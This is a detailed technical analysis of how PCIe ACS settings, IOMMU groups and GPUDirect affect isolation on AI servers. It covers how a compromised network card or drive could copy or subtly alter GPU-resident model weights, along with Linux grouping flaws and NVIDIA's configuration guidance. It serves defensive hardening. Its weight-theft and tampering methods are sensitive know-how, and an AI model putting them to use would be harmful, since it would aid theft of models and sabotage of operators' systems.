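Registration caches could keep weights that a program registered in place exposed for as long as the model runs. A limit on pinned memory reduces how much is exposed at any one time but not the total. If a program loads 144 GB of weights onto a GPU and the library can pin only 32 GB at once, the library would need five rounds, and a device that read the pinned memory in every round would have the GPU's whole share of the model.

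The driver setting `RMForceStaticBar1` could remove this limit if it maps all of the GPU's memory into BAR1, although no NVIDIA document appears to confirm that it does. Such a mapping might also expose the program code and page tables stored in that memory.

### Copying the weights out

The device's driver gives it a list of BAR1 addresses for each registered buffer, in the order the program uses the memory, so an attacker who controls the device doesn't need to guess where the buffers are.

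The attacker also has to interpret the copied bytes. According to Jain and colleagues, PyTorch and vLLM, two common programs for running models, store weights in large, continuous regions that stay in GPU memory for long periods. They argue that this regular layout lets an attacker with a raw copy work out where each layer begins, the shape of each table of numbers and the values themselves. Their defence includes scattering the weights across GPU memory, but this would probably do little against a card that has a registered buffer's address list, because the list gives the order of the pieces.

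A network card can send the data out of the server itself. A model with one trillion parameters at one byte each takes up 1 TB, so copying it would take the following times:

| Speed | Time to copy 1 TB |
|---|---|
| 400 Gb/s, the full speed of one card | 20 seconds |
| 10 Gb/s | 13 minutes |
| 1 Gb/s | 2.2 hours |
| 10 Mb/s | 9.3 days |

Even slow rates matter because the weights don't change while a model answers requests. An attacker could collect the weights in small pieces over days, and the extra traffic would be hard to notice next to a card's normal load.

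Weights sent out of a server through a network card may still be inside the data center, because the cards closest to the GPUs usually connect to the cluster's internal network. In the data center layout that Guo and Tomlinson describe, a separate "access zone" connects the cluster to outside networks. To get out, stolen weights would have to pass through that zone, through storage systems that exchange models with outside parties, or possibly through links between sites. Guo and Tomlinson note that training one model across several data centers exposes internal networks to public infrastructure.

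The server's logs may not record what a compromised card sends, because the card can send packets without involving the operating system. Those packets still pass through network switches and firewalls outside the server, where an operator can look for unexpected destinations or volumes.

A compromised card could also let other machines read the weights. In RDMA, the card checks a remote machine's key before allowing access to a registered buffer. Altered firmware could skip this check, so a remote machine could read the buffer with ordinary RDMA requests.

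A drive has no network connection of its own, but it can keep what it reads until someone retrieves the drive or copies the data from it. Reading GPU memory is useful to the attacker when the drive stores the model's files encrypted, because the GPU needs the weights in readable form to run the model. It gains the attacker nothing if the drive already stores the files unencrypted. According to Jain and colleagues, the weights are unencrypted in GPU memory even in NVIDIA's confidential computing mode, which relies on access controls to protect them.

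### Changing the weights or the code

A card that can read a buffer can usually change it. NVIDIA describes its nvidia-peermem module as giving network cards read and write access to GPU memory. RDMA software can register a buffer as read-only for remote machines, but the card itself enforces that rule, so a card with altered firmware can ignore it.

Overwriting weights with random data would make the model's output useless, and the operator would probably notice. Small, chosen changes are harder to detect. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan et al., 2026) cites earlier attacks that flipped single bits in a model's weights in GPU memory and made the model less accurate or more likely to answer requests it should refuse. Those attackers could change only the bits that happened to be vulnerable, whereas a device with write access through BAR1 could change any exposed weight. An attacker with a full copy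 of the weights could also test each change in advance.

Lin and colleagues also tampered with code in GPU memory. They changed a single instruction in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's matrix calculation library, while PyTorch was running five image-recognition models. The models' accuracy fell from 57–80% to about 0.1%, while their running time changed by less than 7%. They consider this stealthier than changing the weights, because an integrity check can reveal altered weights but users can't inspect the code on the GPU. A network card could do the same only if BAR1 exposed the code, and there is no reason to expose it in an ordinary registration.

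Operators can detect changed weights by comparing a checksum of the copy in GPU memory with a known value, but they have to repeat the check while the model runs. Checking only the file misses any change that a device makes after loading. With GPUDirect Storage, the data goes straight to the GPU and the CPU can't check it on the way, so the check would have to run on the GPU or on a copy read back from it.

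Operators might also mistake tampering for a hardware fault. Guo and Tomlinson describe silent data corruption, in which a faulty processor or accelerator gives wrong results without reporting an error, as a known problem in AI data centers. A few wrong answers from a tampered model could look the same, and an operator might replace the GPU and leave the compromised card in place.

### What researchers have demonstrated

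Researchers have shown most parts of this attack separately. Commercial PCIe boards can read and modify host memory, and ordinary GPUDirect transfers use the direct route to the GPU. No public research appears to show a network card or drive with altered firmware reading or changing a neighbouring GPU's memory without permission. In 2021, *PCIe Device Attacks*, by Khattri, Kodalapura and Nguyen, listed peer-to-peer requests through switches among the areas that still needed research.

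The closest published theft of a model with PCIe hardware is the *Hermes Attack* (2020). The attacker, such as an employee at a company that licenses a model, installs a device on the link between the host and the GPU and records the traffic. Some of the recorded packets are out of order or irrelevant, and NVIDIA doesn't document the commands in them. *Hermes Attack* sorted the packets, worked out the command formats, and rebuilt the model with the same accuracy as the original.

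This attack needs physical access, and the device only observes traffic. A compromised card on another port of the switch wouldn't receive the traffic between the host and the GPU, because the switch sends each packet only towards its destination. The card would have to request the data from GPU memory.

GPUBreach, the attack by Lin and colleagues, goes in the opposite direction, from a corrupted GPU to the host. It starts with an unprivileged program on an NVIDIA RTX A6000. The program uses Rowhammer, the bit-flipping effect that Dumitru and colleagues produced from a PCIe board, to corrupt its own GPU page tables. It can then read and write all GPU memory. The researchers used this access to copy a language model's weights from a running server. They also recovered cryptographic keys in 44 of 1,000 attempts, although each key stayed in memory for only about 0.6 milliseconds.

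Page tables on the GPU can also point to host memory, so the program could make the GPU send DMA requests to the host. The IOMMU was on and translating, which limited the GPU to the buffers that the NVIDIA driver had set up to exchange messages with it. The driver used data from those buffers without checking it, including a value that determined how much data to copy. With a false value, the researchers made the driver overwrite memory outside its buffer and gained root access (full control of the operating system). They found dozens of other places where the driver uses data from the GPU without checking it.

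The host part of the attack needs only control of the GPU, not Rowhammer specifically. The researchers confirmed it on two other GPUs by simulating the bit flips, and on driver versions from 545 to 580. The Rowhammer part requires the GPU's error correction to be off, and the researchers demonstrated it only on GDDR6 memory. Most AI servers use high-bandwidth memory instead, and the researchers knew of no Rowhammer attack on it.

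GPUBreach also qualifies the last row of the table. An IOMMU controls which pages a device can reach but not what the device writes there. Network cards and drives share buffers with their drivers too, so a compromised card might take over the host through a flaw in its driver, even with ACS on and the IOMMU translating. Lin and colleagues point to Thunderclap, which succeeded despite the IOMMU, and to DMARacer, which found driver bugs that a malicious device could trigger by changing shared data at the wrong moment. They propose that the driver copy data from the device into a separate buffer and check the copy before using it.

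If BAR1 exposed the GPU's page tables, a network card that could write to them might use the GPU to attack the host. Ordinary registrations don't cover the page tables, and no one appears to have demonstrated this attack.

A translating IOMMU does prevent two other Rowhammer attacks from 2026, GDDRHammer and GeForge. Both need the IOMMU to be off, according to Schneier on Security. Andrew Kwong, a co-author of GDDRHammer, says it gives an attacker access to all of the CPU's memory. heise online's *GPUBreach* reports that GeForge can open a root shell, a command line with full control of the machine, but that GDDRHammer can't.

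Attacking the host from its GPU is an older idea. Zhu and colleagues (2017) ran malicious code on a small auxiliary processor inside an NVIDIA GPU to read and write arbitrary CPU memory. They also found ways around the IOMMU. Their work shows that firmware-level control of a device can be enough for such an attack, but again the attack went from the GPU to host memory.

### Whether the switch itself is trustworthy

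The switch enforces ACS, so the settings protect the GPU only if the switch's hardware and firmware work as intended. Khattri, Kodalapura and Nguyen, security researchers at Intel, examined switches made by PLX. A small memory chip on the board stores a switch's port configuration and, in some models, firmware for a built-in processor. They changed the chip's contents so that the switch reported an invalid identity. The switch and every device below it disappeared from the system, and software couldn't restore them.

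The researchers also found a debugging feature that let host software make the switch send PCIe packets with any contents. The hardware had no way to turn it off. Attackers could use it to send other parts of the machine requests that appeared to come from elsewhere.

These findings show that a switch can be a source of malicious requests and that its stored configuration can be open to change, but neither shows someone turning off ACS from inside a switch. A switch with malicious firmware could ignore its redirect settings, copy the traffic that passes through it, or give requests a false requester ID. kernullist's *About PCIe DMA Cheats* describes this last attack as fundamentally compromising isolation.

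Khattri and colleagues recommend checking the switch's firmware at start-up, write-protecting the configuration chip and locking the debugging features. They also recommend keeping the IOMMU active and enabling source validation at the ports, but the vendors' scripts for disabling ACS turn off source validation.

Linux can't tell from a switch's reported ACS settings whether the switch is enforcing them. In June 2026 kernel developers discussed how to carry ACS settings over when a server starts a new kernel without restarting its devices. Pranjal Shrivastava worried that a firmware exploit could make a device report false settings. Jason Gunthorpe replied that a device can also ignore the settings, and that this part of the kernel shouldn't try to handle actively hostile devices. Shrivastava then asked what would happen if a switch lost its redirect setting during the handover while two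 of its devices belonged to different virtual machines, which could remove the isolation between them without an error.

The problem is worse when the switch is inside the network card, as in NVIDIA's ConnectX-8. If the card's firmware can control that switch, an attacker who compromises the card also controls the ACS settings meant to contain it. ACS on the card's internal ports would then offer no protection, but ACS settings in a separate switch or at the root port would still apply to traffic the card sends through them.

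### Why an attacker might choose this route

An attacker with root access to the host doesn't need a compromised device to steal model weights. In a test reported in *Tessera* (2026), a proposal for encrypting weights on small AI computers, a process with root access recovered the weights of three small models byte for byte without exploiting any flaw. The test ran on a Jetson AGX Xavier, an NVIDIA computer whose CPU and GPU share memory. On a server, root access gives an attacker control of the GPU's driver and the programs that load the model. Jain and colleagues exclude a compromised host from their threat model because no defence based on software alone could resist it.

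Compromised firmware is useful mainly to attackers who don't have root access or can't keep it. An attacker in the supply chain may control a card before any operating system runs on the server. An attacker who briefly gains root access could install malicious firmware, then keep access to the GPU after the operator finds the intrusion and reinstalls the system. Reading GPU memory from the card also leaves fewer traces than running a program on the host.

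Firmware attacks are difficult, however. Manufacturers usually sign firmware so that a device rejects altered versions, and an attacker then needs a flaw in the device, a stolen signing key or help from inside the supply chain. The attacker also has to understand undocumented hardware well enough to send custom requests without disrupting the card's normal work.

Skilled teams have done comparable work. NVIDIA's offensive security researchers found 18 vulnerabilities and built nine working exploits in the firmware of baseboard management controllers, the small processors that let administrators manage servers remotely. This shows that data center firmware can contain many exploitable flaws, although these controllers aren't network cards. Devices can also lack signature checks. Lin and colleagues describe Thunderspy, an attack on Thunderbolt controllers that didn't verify their firmware,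 although the attacker needed physical access.

The value of stolen weights could justify the cost of such an attack. Jain and colleagues point out that training a leading model takes months of engineering and millions of dollars of computing, while someone who steals the weights can run the model for almost nothing by comparison. Large AI clusters also contain thousands of similar servers, so one working firmware exploit could work on many of them. The attack is more plausible for a government or another well-funded group than for an ordinary criminal, who would usually find it cheaper to steal an administrator's password. Guo and Tomlinson expect AI to lower the cost of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in general, which would let more groups attack device firmware.

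## How do ACS settings decide which devices can go to different virtual machines?

Linux sorts a server's devices into IOMMU groups according to the ACS settings it finds at start-up. An IOMMU group is the smallest set of devices that Linux treats as isolated from all others, and an operator can't divide one between virtual machines. If the settings change later, or Linux interprets them incorrectly, two customers' virtual machines could receive devices that can reach each other's memory.

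### Handing a device to a virtual machine

A virtual machine, or guest, can control a physical device directly, which is much faster than having the host copy all of its data. On Linux this usually works through VFIO and QEMU:

1. The operator detaches the device from its normal driver on the host and attaches it to VFIO's driver, vfio-pci.
2. QEMU asks VFIO to map the guest's RAM for the device. The IOMMU's page tables then translate the guest's physical addresses to the host's.
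3. The guest loads the ordinary driver for the device and gives the device guest addresses to read and write.
4. The IOMMU translates each request and blocks addresses that QEMU hasn't mapped.

The customer controls the guest's operating system and can make the device send requests to any address. Unlike the attacks on bare-metal servers described above, this doesn't require altered firmware. The IOMMU blocks an unauthorized request only if the request reaches it.

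Suppose guest 1 has a network card, guest 2 has a GPU under the same switch, and request redirect is off at the card's port. Guest 1 can make the card write to an address in the GPU's window, and the switch delivers the write. Guest 1 doesn't know where the window is on the host, but it can try addresses until a read returns data. If the host's disk controller were there instead of the GPU, guest 1 could write to the controller's registers and start transfers with the host's permissions.

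Linux therefore assigns whole groups. According to Jason Gunthorpe, two devices must be in the same group if either can send traffic to the other. Linux also groups devices that the IOMMU can't tell apart, such as cards behind a bridge to conventional PCI, whose requests can all arrive with the same requester ID.

Before a guest can use one device in a group, the operator has to detach the other devices, except bridges and switch ports, from their normal host drivers. The guest doesn't have to receive those other devices, but neither the host nor another guest can use them in the meantime. If one of them still has its normal driver, QEMU reports that the group "is not viable" and the virtual machine doesn't start.

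### Two devices under one switch

In the earlier example, the switch's port A leads to a network card and port B leads to a GPU. Linux counts each port as a device, so with the root port and the switch's upstream port, there are six devices. How they should be grouped depends on whether the four controls that Linux turns on by default are on at ports A and B.

| Default ACS controls | Direct access between the card and the GPU | Correct groups |
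|---|---|---|
| On at both ports | None | Six groups of one device each |
| Off at both ports | In both directions | The root port alone, the upstream port alone, and the other four devices together |
| Off at port A only | From the card to the GPU | The same three groups |
| Off at port B only | From the GPU to the card | The same three groups |

In the first row, the operator can give the card to one guest and the GPU to another. In the other rows, both must go to the same guest, or one must stay unused.

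Turning off ACS redirect on one port can merge the IOMMU groups of a whole switch. If the switch has eight devices, the device at that port can reach the other seven directly, so all eight belong in the same group. An operator who turns off redirect to speed up one path can therefore lose the ability to assign that switch's devices to different customers.

The groups are also reliable only if the switch does what its registers indicate. In July 2026 Helgaas accepted a workaround for a six-port Pericom switch whose request redirect doesn't work, according to the manufacturer's list of faults. Linux's list of hardware exceptions can cover only reported faults.

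### Settings that change after the groups exist

The kernel works out a device's group when it adds the device, which is during start-up for built-in hardware. It doesn't recalculate the group if someone later changes a port's ACS settings with `setpci`. VFIO checks the group, not the port's registers.

An operator could easily create this mismatch with the vendors' scripts for turning off ACS, which run after every reboot. Suppose a cloud company runs such a script on all its GPU servers and later uses some of them for virtual machines. At each boot, Linux turns ACS on and puts the card and the GPU in separate groups, and then the script turns ACS off. The groups listed under `/sys/kernel/iommu_groups` don't change, so VFIO still lets the operator give the two devices to different guests. To confirm that the devices are isolated, the operator would have to check that `lspci -vvv` shows `ReqRedir+`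 on the `ACSCtl` line of every downstream port.

A kernel bug in early 2026 produced the opposite mismatch. Kohler (2026), replying to *Enable ACS only after configuring IOMMU for OF platforms*, reported that some machines went from about 90 groups to about 60 after an update to Linux 6.12. One virtual machine no longer started because its storage controller now shared a group with the server's NVMe boot disk. The two devices are under different root ports, but those ports are functions of one device, and Linux had merged the ports and the devices under them into one group.

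The patch that caused this was meant to turn on ACS correctly on "OF platforms", machines that describe their hardware to the kernel through a data structure called a device tree, not on AMD or Intel servers. Sadhasivam (2026), in *Revert "PCI: Enable ACS after configuring IOMMU for OF platforms"*, explains that kernels before 6.15 carry out two start-up steps in a different order from later ones, so the patch turned ACS on only after Linux had formed the groups. The groups stayed merged even though the ports then isolated the devices. When Kohler reported the problem on 3 April, Sadhasivam had already submitted patches to undo the change, but the maintainers of the older kernels hadn't yet applied them.

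Merged groups like these are safe but inconvenient because the virtual machine fails to start, whereas groups that are too small are dangerous and cause no error.

### The flaw in Linux's grouping

An operator can also turn off redirect with a kernel boot option. The kernel normally applies the option before it forms the groups, so the groups should reflect it. But in *Fix incorrect iommu_groups with PCIe switches*, the first version of a 2025 patch series, Gunthorpe showed that Linux still put the two devices in separate groups with ACS off at both downstream ports, which he called "a serious failure for the VFIO security model".

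The old code started at each device and only looked upwards. In the example, it did the following:

1. For port A, it moved straight to the switch's upstream port and checked the path from there to the root complex. That path was isolated, so port A got its own group.
2. For port B, it did the same, and port B got another group.
3. For the card, it moved to port A, found ACS off, and put the card in port A's group.
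4. For the GPU, it moved to port B, found ACS off, and put the GPU in port B's group.

A request can cross between ports A and B on the switch's internal bus, but the code skipped that bus and so never compared the two ports. Gunthorpe's summary describes single-device groups, whereas in these steps each device shares a group with its own port. Under either grouping, VFIO would have allowed the card and the GPU to be assigned to different guests.

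The flaw also affects the case where only port A has ACS off. The GPU's own path is fully isolated, so the old code gave the GPU its own group. But according to the September version of the series, ACS limits only what a device can send, so the card could still write to the GPU. A check that only looks upwards from the GPU misses this because the faulty setting is on a neighbouring port.

Linux turns on redirect by default when it has an IOMMU driver, so the flaw mattered mainly on machines where someone had turned redirect off. Gunthorpe thought the flaw had gone unnoticed because few people used the boot options. In the July version, Gunthorpe added that users were probably pleased to have smaller groups and unaware of the security problem. Williamson suspected that some switches had hidden the flaw by presenting their downstream ports as functions of one device, which Linux checks separately,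 but Gunthorpe couldn't find a switch that does this.

### The proposed fix

Gunthorpe's patches check isolation for each bus instead of each device. A link between a downstream port and its device counts as isolated because nothing else is on it. A switch's internal bus counts as isolated only if every downstream port on it has all four controls enabled. When the kernel, working downward, reaches a bus that isn't isolated, it puts that bus and everything below it in one group. It marks the group so that devices it finds further down join automatically.

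This works only if the kernel handles a switch before the devices below it. The old code also depended on that order but didn't enforce it, so it could silently create groups that were too small. The new code postpones handling a device until its upstream port has a group. Helgaas, who reviewed the patch, mostly asked for clearer wording, including an explicit statement of the required order.

The series makes some groups smaller. Up to version 6.16, Linux assumed that the functions of a card could reach each other unless the card had suitable ACS settings or was on a list of exceptions. The September version assumes that functions with no ACS at all can't reach each other, because the standard requires request redirect in any function that supports peer-to-peer requests to the others. Gunthorpe acknowledged that some older devices ignore this rule. If an old card passes requests between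 its functions, they would appear isolated from each other when they aren't.

In tests on an NVIDIA Grace system with five PCIe switches from two vendors, the groups became larger, as intended. On five Intel desktop and laptop platforms, the July version changed nothing, but the September version split the functions inside the root complex into separate groups on all five.

Gunthorpe expected the fix to disrupt existing users. People who had turned ACS off might find that two devices now shared a group, and would have to turn ACS back on to assign the devices separately. Gunthorpe therefore recommended that anyone adding the fix to an older kernel also include the boot option for setting individual ACS bits, so that users could turn on only the controls they needed.

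Linux doesn't appear to have merged the series. The last four patches covered the ACS Enhanced Capability, and Wang's 2026 patches for the same capability suggest that Linux hadn't merged those four. The evidence on the grouping patches is less direct, since no one seems to have announced that they were accepted or rejected. Until a kernel release includes the grouping patches, an operator who assigns devices under one switch to different guests should check the ACS settings of every port on that switch rather than rely on the groups.

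Matlack (2026) also took the upward-looking approach in *Require preserved devices are in immutable singleton IOMMU groups*, which proposed a rule for servers that switch to a new kernel while guests keep their devices. A device would qualify only if it is alone in its group and every bridge above it has the required ACS controls on. By Gunthorpe's reasoning, the ports next to the device matter too, because changing one could also break the isolation.

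Matlack's rule excludes groups with several devices. In a message that Khawaja (2026) quotes in the same discussion, Gunthorpe wrote that such groups didn't fully work the last time his team tried them in the software that runs virtual machines. So even an operator who plans to give the card and the GPU to the same guest has a practical reason to keep them in separate groups.

SR-IOV, a PCIe feature, lets one device present many "virtual functions", each of which can be assigned to a different guest. Isolation between those functions depends on the device itself, because their requests may never leave it. Gunthorpe found the standard's language on ACS and SR-IOV confusing, and the patches don't address it.

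### How ATS gives a guest a direct path

Keeping redirect on isolates guests from each other but slows transfers between devices in the same guest. Turning it off made no difference in Yan's virtual machines, because guest addresses normally don't match the GPU's window on the host. Suppose the GPU's window starts at 0x2000_0000_0000 on the host and QEMU presents it to the guest at 0x0380_0000_0000, an invented address. To write to the location 1 GiB into the window, the guest gives the card doing the write the address 0x0380_4000_0000.

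With Address Translation Services (ATS), the card gets the host address first:

1. The card sends the IOMMU a translation request for 0x0380_4000_0000.
2. The IOMMU looks up the address in the card's page tables. QEMU must have mapped the GPU's window there as well as the guest's RAM.
3. The IOMMU returns the host address, 0x2000_4000_0000, and the card stores it in its own translation cache.
4. The card sends the write with the host address and marks it as translated.
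5. The switch finds the address in port B's window and can send the write straight to the GPU.

The card can reuse the stored translation for later writes to the same page, so only the first write waits for the IOMMU. If the guest gives the card an unmapped address, the IOMMU returns no usable translation. A card that follows the protocol therefore can't reach another guest's GPU.

The fifth step also depends on the settings at port A:

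| Request redirect | Direct translated P2P | Card's write with a guest address | Card's write with a translated address |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | Up to the root complex | Up to the root complex |
| On | On | Up to the root complex | Straight to the GPU |
| Off | Either | Usually up, since few guest addresses match a window | Straight to the GPU |

Linux uses the settings in the first row by default, so ATS alone doesn't open the direct path. With the settings in the third row, a guest can reach a neighbouring device by choosing an address that falls within that device's address window.

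NVIDIA's guide for its NCCL library says that virtual machines need ACS, so it can't be turned off, and that network cards need ATS for the best performance. AMD's guide says ACS can stay on in virtualized environments as long as ATS is on too. It also tells administrators to check that the PCIe switch's firmware allows peer-to-peer traffic, and to ask the server's manufacturer for new firmware if it doesn't. Neither guide mentions direct translated P2P, so an administrator who follows the advice exactly might turn on ATS and see little improvement.

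### What ATS asks operators to trust

With ATS, the IOMMU checks an address only when the card asks for its translation. After that, the operator depends on the card to use the translated address correctly.

A card with altered firmware can mark invented addresses as translated, which on a shared server could let it write to another guest's GPU. A guest that controls only the card's driver shouldn't be able to do this, because the card's hardware or firmware sets the mark. ATS is therefore risky if guests can install their own firmware, but reasonable otherwise.

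IOMMU groups don't reflect this dependence. Linux requires four ACS controls for isolation and doesn't check direct translated P2P. Turning it on therefore leaves the card and the GPU in separate groups, even though the port then sends some of the card's requests directly to the GPU.

The card must also delete a stored translation when the host invalidates it, and confirm that it has done so. For example, if a guest shuts down and the host gives one of its pages to another guest, the host changes the IOMMU's page tables and sends the card an invalidation request. If the card kept the old translation, it could continue writing to a page that now belongs to the other guest, because the IOMMU wouldn't translate or check the address again.

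*Quarantine device upon ATC invalidation timeout* (Chen, 2026) describes this failure on Arm's version of the IOMMU. If a device doesn't respond to an invalidation request in time, the Linux driver skips the error, which can lead to silent data corruption. Chen's patches would quarantine the device instead. In Chen's case a hardware fault causes the timeout, but malicious firmware could also ignore the requests.

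### Hypervisor options for devices of one guest

An operator might prefer to relax ACS only between devices that belong to the same guest. Some hypervisors have settings for peer-to-peer access within a guest, though neither NVIDIA's nor AMD's guide covers them. VMware's ESXi has a per-VM setting, `pciPassthru.RelaxACSforP2P`. QEMU's `x-nv-gpudirect-clique` option only gives the NVIDIA driver in the guest information about which GPUs can reach each other, and doesn't change the switch.

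Request redirect and direct translated P2P each apply to all of a port's peers, so neither can distinguish the guest's own GPU from another customer's. If the hypervisor turns on direct translated P2P for the card, the port will send translated requests to either GPU. The IOMMU keeps the card away from the other customer's GPU by never giving it a translation for that GPU's window.

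## Can an operator open one direct path and keep the others closed?

An operator can open a direct path in one direction and keep the reverse closed. ACS settings act on the port above the sending device, so a network card can send requests straight to a GPU while the GPU's requests go up to the root complex. Linux has boot options for this, and NVIDIA requires such one-way settings on its Grace Blackwell servers. But the network card can still reach all the GPU memory that BAR1 exposes, and Linux can't limit the open path to one peer when several devices share a switch.

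### The boot options

The older option, `pci=disable_acs_redir=`, dates from 2018. Logan Gunthorpe designed it to turn off request redirect, completion redirect and egress control at chosen ports. The administrator lists the ports on the kernel's command line, separated by semicolons. Linux turns these controls off at the listed ports even if the firmware turned them on.

The `pci=disable_acs_redir=` option can't turn a control on or treat requests and completions differently. Sagar's 2024 option, `pci=config_acs=`, lets an operator set each of the seven original ACS bits separately for each port. If the command line names a port in both options, `config_acs` takes precedence.

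Each entry consists of a string of flags, an @ sign and a device, such as `xx110x1@0009:02:00.0`. The rightmost flag is bit 0 (source validation), and the leftmost of seven is bit 6 (direct translated P2P). A `1` turns the control on, a `0` turns it off, and an `x` leaves it unchanged. In this example, source validation, completion redirect and upstream forwarding are on, and request redirect is off.

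For `x`, "unchanged" means the value that the firmware set, not Linux's default. Naming a port in either option therefore discards Linux's defaults for every bit that the option doesn't mention. The table shows the results for a port where the firmware left all controls off and Linux would normally set 0x1D. The first two results come from boot logs in Tushar Dave's 2025 fix to the options, and the third follows from the same code.

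| Option for the port | Resulting value | Controls that are on |
|---|---|---|
| `config_acs` with `101xxxx` | 0x50 | Upstream forwarding, direct translated P2P |
| `disable_acs_redir` | 0x00 | None |
| `config_acs` with `10x` | 0x04 | Request redirect |

The second result is surprising, because the original code left source validation and upstream forwarding on.

The third string comes from the kernel documentation, where it applies to every device with ACS. A port with this setting redirects requests, but the ports above it may have upstream forwarding off, and the PCIe standard doesn't define what they then do with a redirected request. An administrator should write out all the bits rather than copy the example. The example also originally lacked the device part, so the kernel would have rejected it. Odaki (2024), in *Documentation*, corrected it to `10x@pci:0:0`, where the zeros match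 any manufacturer and model.

In early versions of the code, if the command line listed several devices, `config_acs` configured the first and then stopped with an error. The same change also broke `disable_acs_redir`. In one of Dave's logs, the kernel wrote 0xffdf to a port, which left request redirect on. Ubuntu developer Jacob Martin tested the option with the fix on an NVIDIA DGX GH200, then submitted both for Ubuntu 24.04 (*Backport pci=config_acs parameter with fix commit*, 2025).

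The semicolon can also cause trouble, because a boot loader may interpret it before the kernel receives the list. Wang's 2026 patches would update the documentation to recommend putting the parameter in quotation marks.

### Four policies

Sagar lists four popular ways to use the option, and the table matches each to settings for a network card and a GPU under one switch. NVIDIA uses these strings in *rdma topo* (2025), a program that works out ACS settings for a given server.

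| Policy | Port above the card | Port above the GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Full prevention, which is Linux's default | `xx111x1` | `xx111x1` |
| Only requests with translated addresses go direct | `1x111x1` | `xx111x1` |
| The card can reach the GPU directly, but not the reverse | `xx110x1` | `xx101x1` |
| All traffic goes direct | `xx000x0` | `xx000x0` |

NVIDIA's program uses the second policy for virtual machines and the fourth for bare-metal servers with an ordinary shared switch. The second policy includes direct translated P2P, which the vendors' guides leave out. Yan's slides list that bit, along with ATS at both the root complex and the card, in the setup that brought a virtual machine to full speed.

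On bare metal, the program is more selective than the scripts in the vendors' guides. It clears the controls at the ports above GPUs and NVIDIA network cards, at switches built into those cards, and at the root ports of NVIDIA's own processors. The port above a drive on an ordinary switch keeps Linux's defaults. The drive's requests to a GPU therefore still go up to the root port, but the program has turned off upstream forwarding there, so the standard doesn't define what happens to them. Operators who use GPUDirect Storage with drives under the same switch would need to test this combination.

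Jason Gunthorpe said the kernel can't choose a policy by itself because it doesn't know whether two devices have drivers that support peer-to-peer transfers, or what faults the root complex has. Helgaas called it unfortunate that the option needs so much expert knowledge. Gunthorpe replied that system suppliers provide the instructions and that, as far as he knew, an earlier idea to put this information in firmware tables had made no progress.

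Changing the policy also means rebooting, because Linux forms IOMMU groups only once. Gunthorpe suggested that Linux could one day record separately which devices share address translation and which share a security boundary, since it might be possible to change the security boundary while the server runs. He knew of nobody working on it.

### NVIDIA's settings for Grace Blackwell

A Grace Blackwell server combines NVIDIA's Grace processors with its Blackwell GPUs. In the version with ConnectX-8 network cards, each card appears in two places in the PCIe tree. Its main function, which the network driver controls, connects to the processor by one route. A second function, called Data Direct, is under the same switch as a GPU. NVIDIA's *Networking Linux Kernel Patch Support for ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9* describes it as a side DMA engine that avoids the processor's PCIe bandwidth limits.

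NVIDIA's guide to testing GPUDirect RDMA on these servers includes a listing in which one card's main function has the address 0000:03:00.0, its Data Direct function has 0009:03:00.0, and the GPU has 0009:06:00.0. The first four digits identify the PCI segment, a separately numbered part of the machine. The Data Direct function and the GPU are in the same segment, and the main function is in a different one.

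NVIDIA gives three different settings, using "bridge" for a downstream port of the switch:

| Control | Bridge above the GPU (`xx101x1`) | Bridge above Data Direct (`xx110x1`) | Root port (`xx111x0`) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit 0, source validation | On | On | Off |
| Bit 2, request redirect | On | Off | On |
| Bit 3, completion redirect | Off | On | On |
| Bit 4, upstream forwarding | On | On | On |

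Bits 1, 5 and 6 keep the firmware's values. The next table follows each kind of packet that can pass between the two devices.

| Packet | Where it enters the switch | What the switch does |
|---|---|---|
| The card's read or write request to the GPU | Bridge above Data Direct | Sends it straight to the GPU |
| The GPU's data in reply to the card's read | Bridge above the GPU | Sends it straight to the card |
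| The GPU's read or write request to the card | Bridge above the GPU | Sends it up to the root port |
| The card's data in reply to the GPU's read | Bridge above Data Direct | Sends it up, unless it allows relaxed ordering |

Every transfer that the card starts is direct in both directions, and every transfer that the GPU starts takes the longer route. This is why the request and completion bits are set oppositely at each bridge. When the card sends data from GPU memory to another server, the data arrives in the GPU's completions. If the GPU's bridge redirected those completions, the card's small read requests would travel directly, but the data would take the longer route.

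NVIDIA doesn't explain the choice. The GPU's bridge redirects the GPU's writes but not its completions, so a completion can overtake an earlier write. NVIDIA may consider this harmless here because a GPU has little reason to write to the Data Direct function. By PCI-SIG's reasoning, completion redirect on the other bridge doesn't improve ordering, because that bridge redirects no requests, but it does keep the GPU's reads off the direct path.

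According to a comment in the source code of *rdma topo*, turning off source validation at the root port forces everything below it into one IOMMU group, which avoids kernel bugs in grouping devices with irregular ACS settings. Without this workaround, Linux could put the GPU in a group of its own even though the card can write to it directly. This loses little protection, because both bridges still reject requests with a forged bus number before they reach the root port, although a malicious switch could still forge the number itself.

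Because they share a group, the GPU and the Data Direct function also can't go to different virtual machines. NVIDIA's GPU driver has a safety check that fails if the groups are wrong, and the setting `NVreg_GrdmaPciTopoCheckOverride` turns the check off.

### How administrators apply these settings

Jason Gunthorpe, in *kernel-boot*, added the program to a standard package of RDMA software because recent NVIDIA systems need what he called "special asymmetric ACS". The command `rdma_topo write-grub-acs` finds the right ports and writes the `config_acs` parameter, with quotation marks, into the boot loader's configuration. With invented addresses for the ports, the parameter would look like this:

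`pci=config_acs="xx111x0@0009:00:00.0;xx110x1@0009:02:00.0;xx101x1@0009:02:01.0"`

The settings take effect at the next reboot. For kernels without `config_acs`, the program can write the registers with `setpci` instead, but Gunthorpe doesn't recommend it. Writing them this way leaves the groups wrong, so the administrator has to turn off the GPU driver's safety check. According to a warning in the code, unprivileged programs could then trigger hardware failures across the platform.

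Linux may also undo changes made with `setpci`. *Fix __initdata issue with "pci=disable_acs_redir" parameter* describes a crash in a test version of Linux 5.0 that occurred while the kernel was reapplying its ACS settings to restore a port it had powered down. This step keeps values from the boot options but may overwrite values that an administrator wrote later.

NVIDIA generally advises turning ACS off, but its advice for these servers is different. NVIDIA's older DGX systems came with a package, `nvidia-acs-disable`, which its *DGX Software Stack* describes as disabling the PCIe ACS capability. An earlier edition of that list includes the package for the DGX A100 and the DGX-2. In the Grace Blackwell guide, NVIDIA now tells users to remove the package so that it doesn't forcibly disable ACS. According to the history in NVIDIA's (2025) introduction to the guide, the current flags date from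 28 August 2025, six weeks after the first release.

NVIDIA's NCCL guide still contains the script that writes `0000` to every device with ACS. The guide doesn't mention Grace Blackwell servers, where running the script would remove the settings that GPUDirect needs.

### What the one-way path leaves open

The settings close the direct path from the GPU to the card. If an attacker took over the GPU, its requests to the Data Direct function would go through the root port, where a translating IOMMU could block them.

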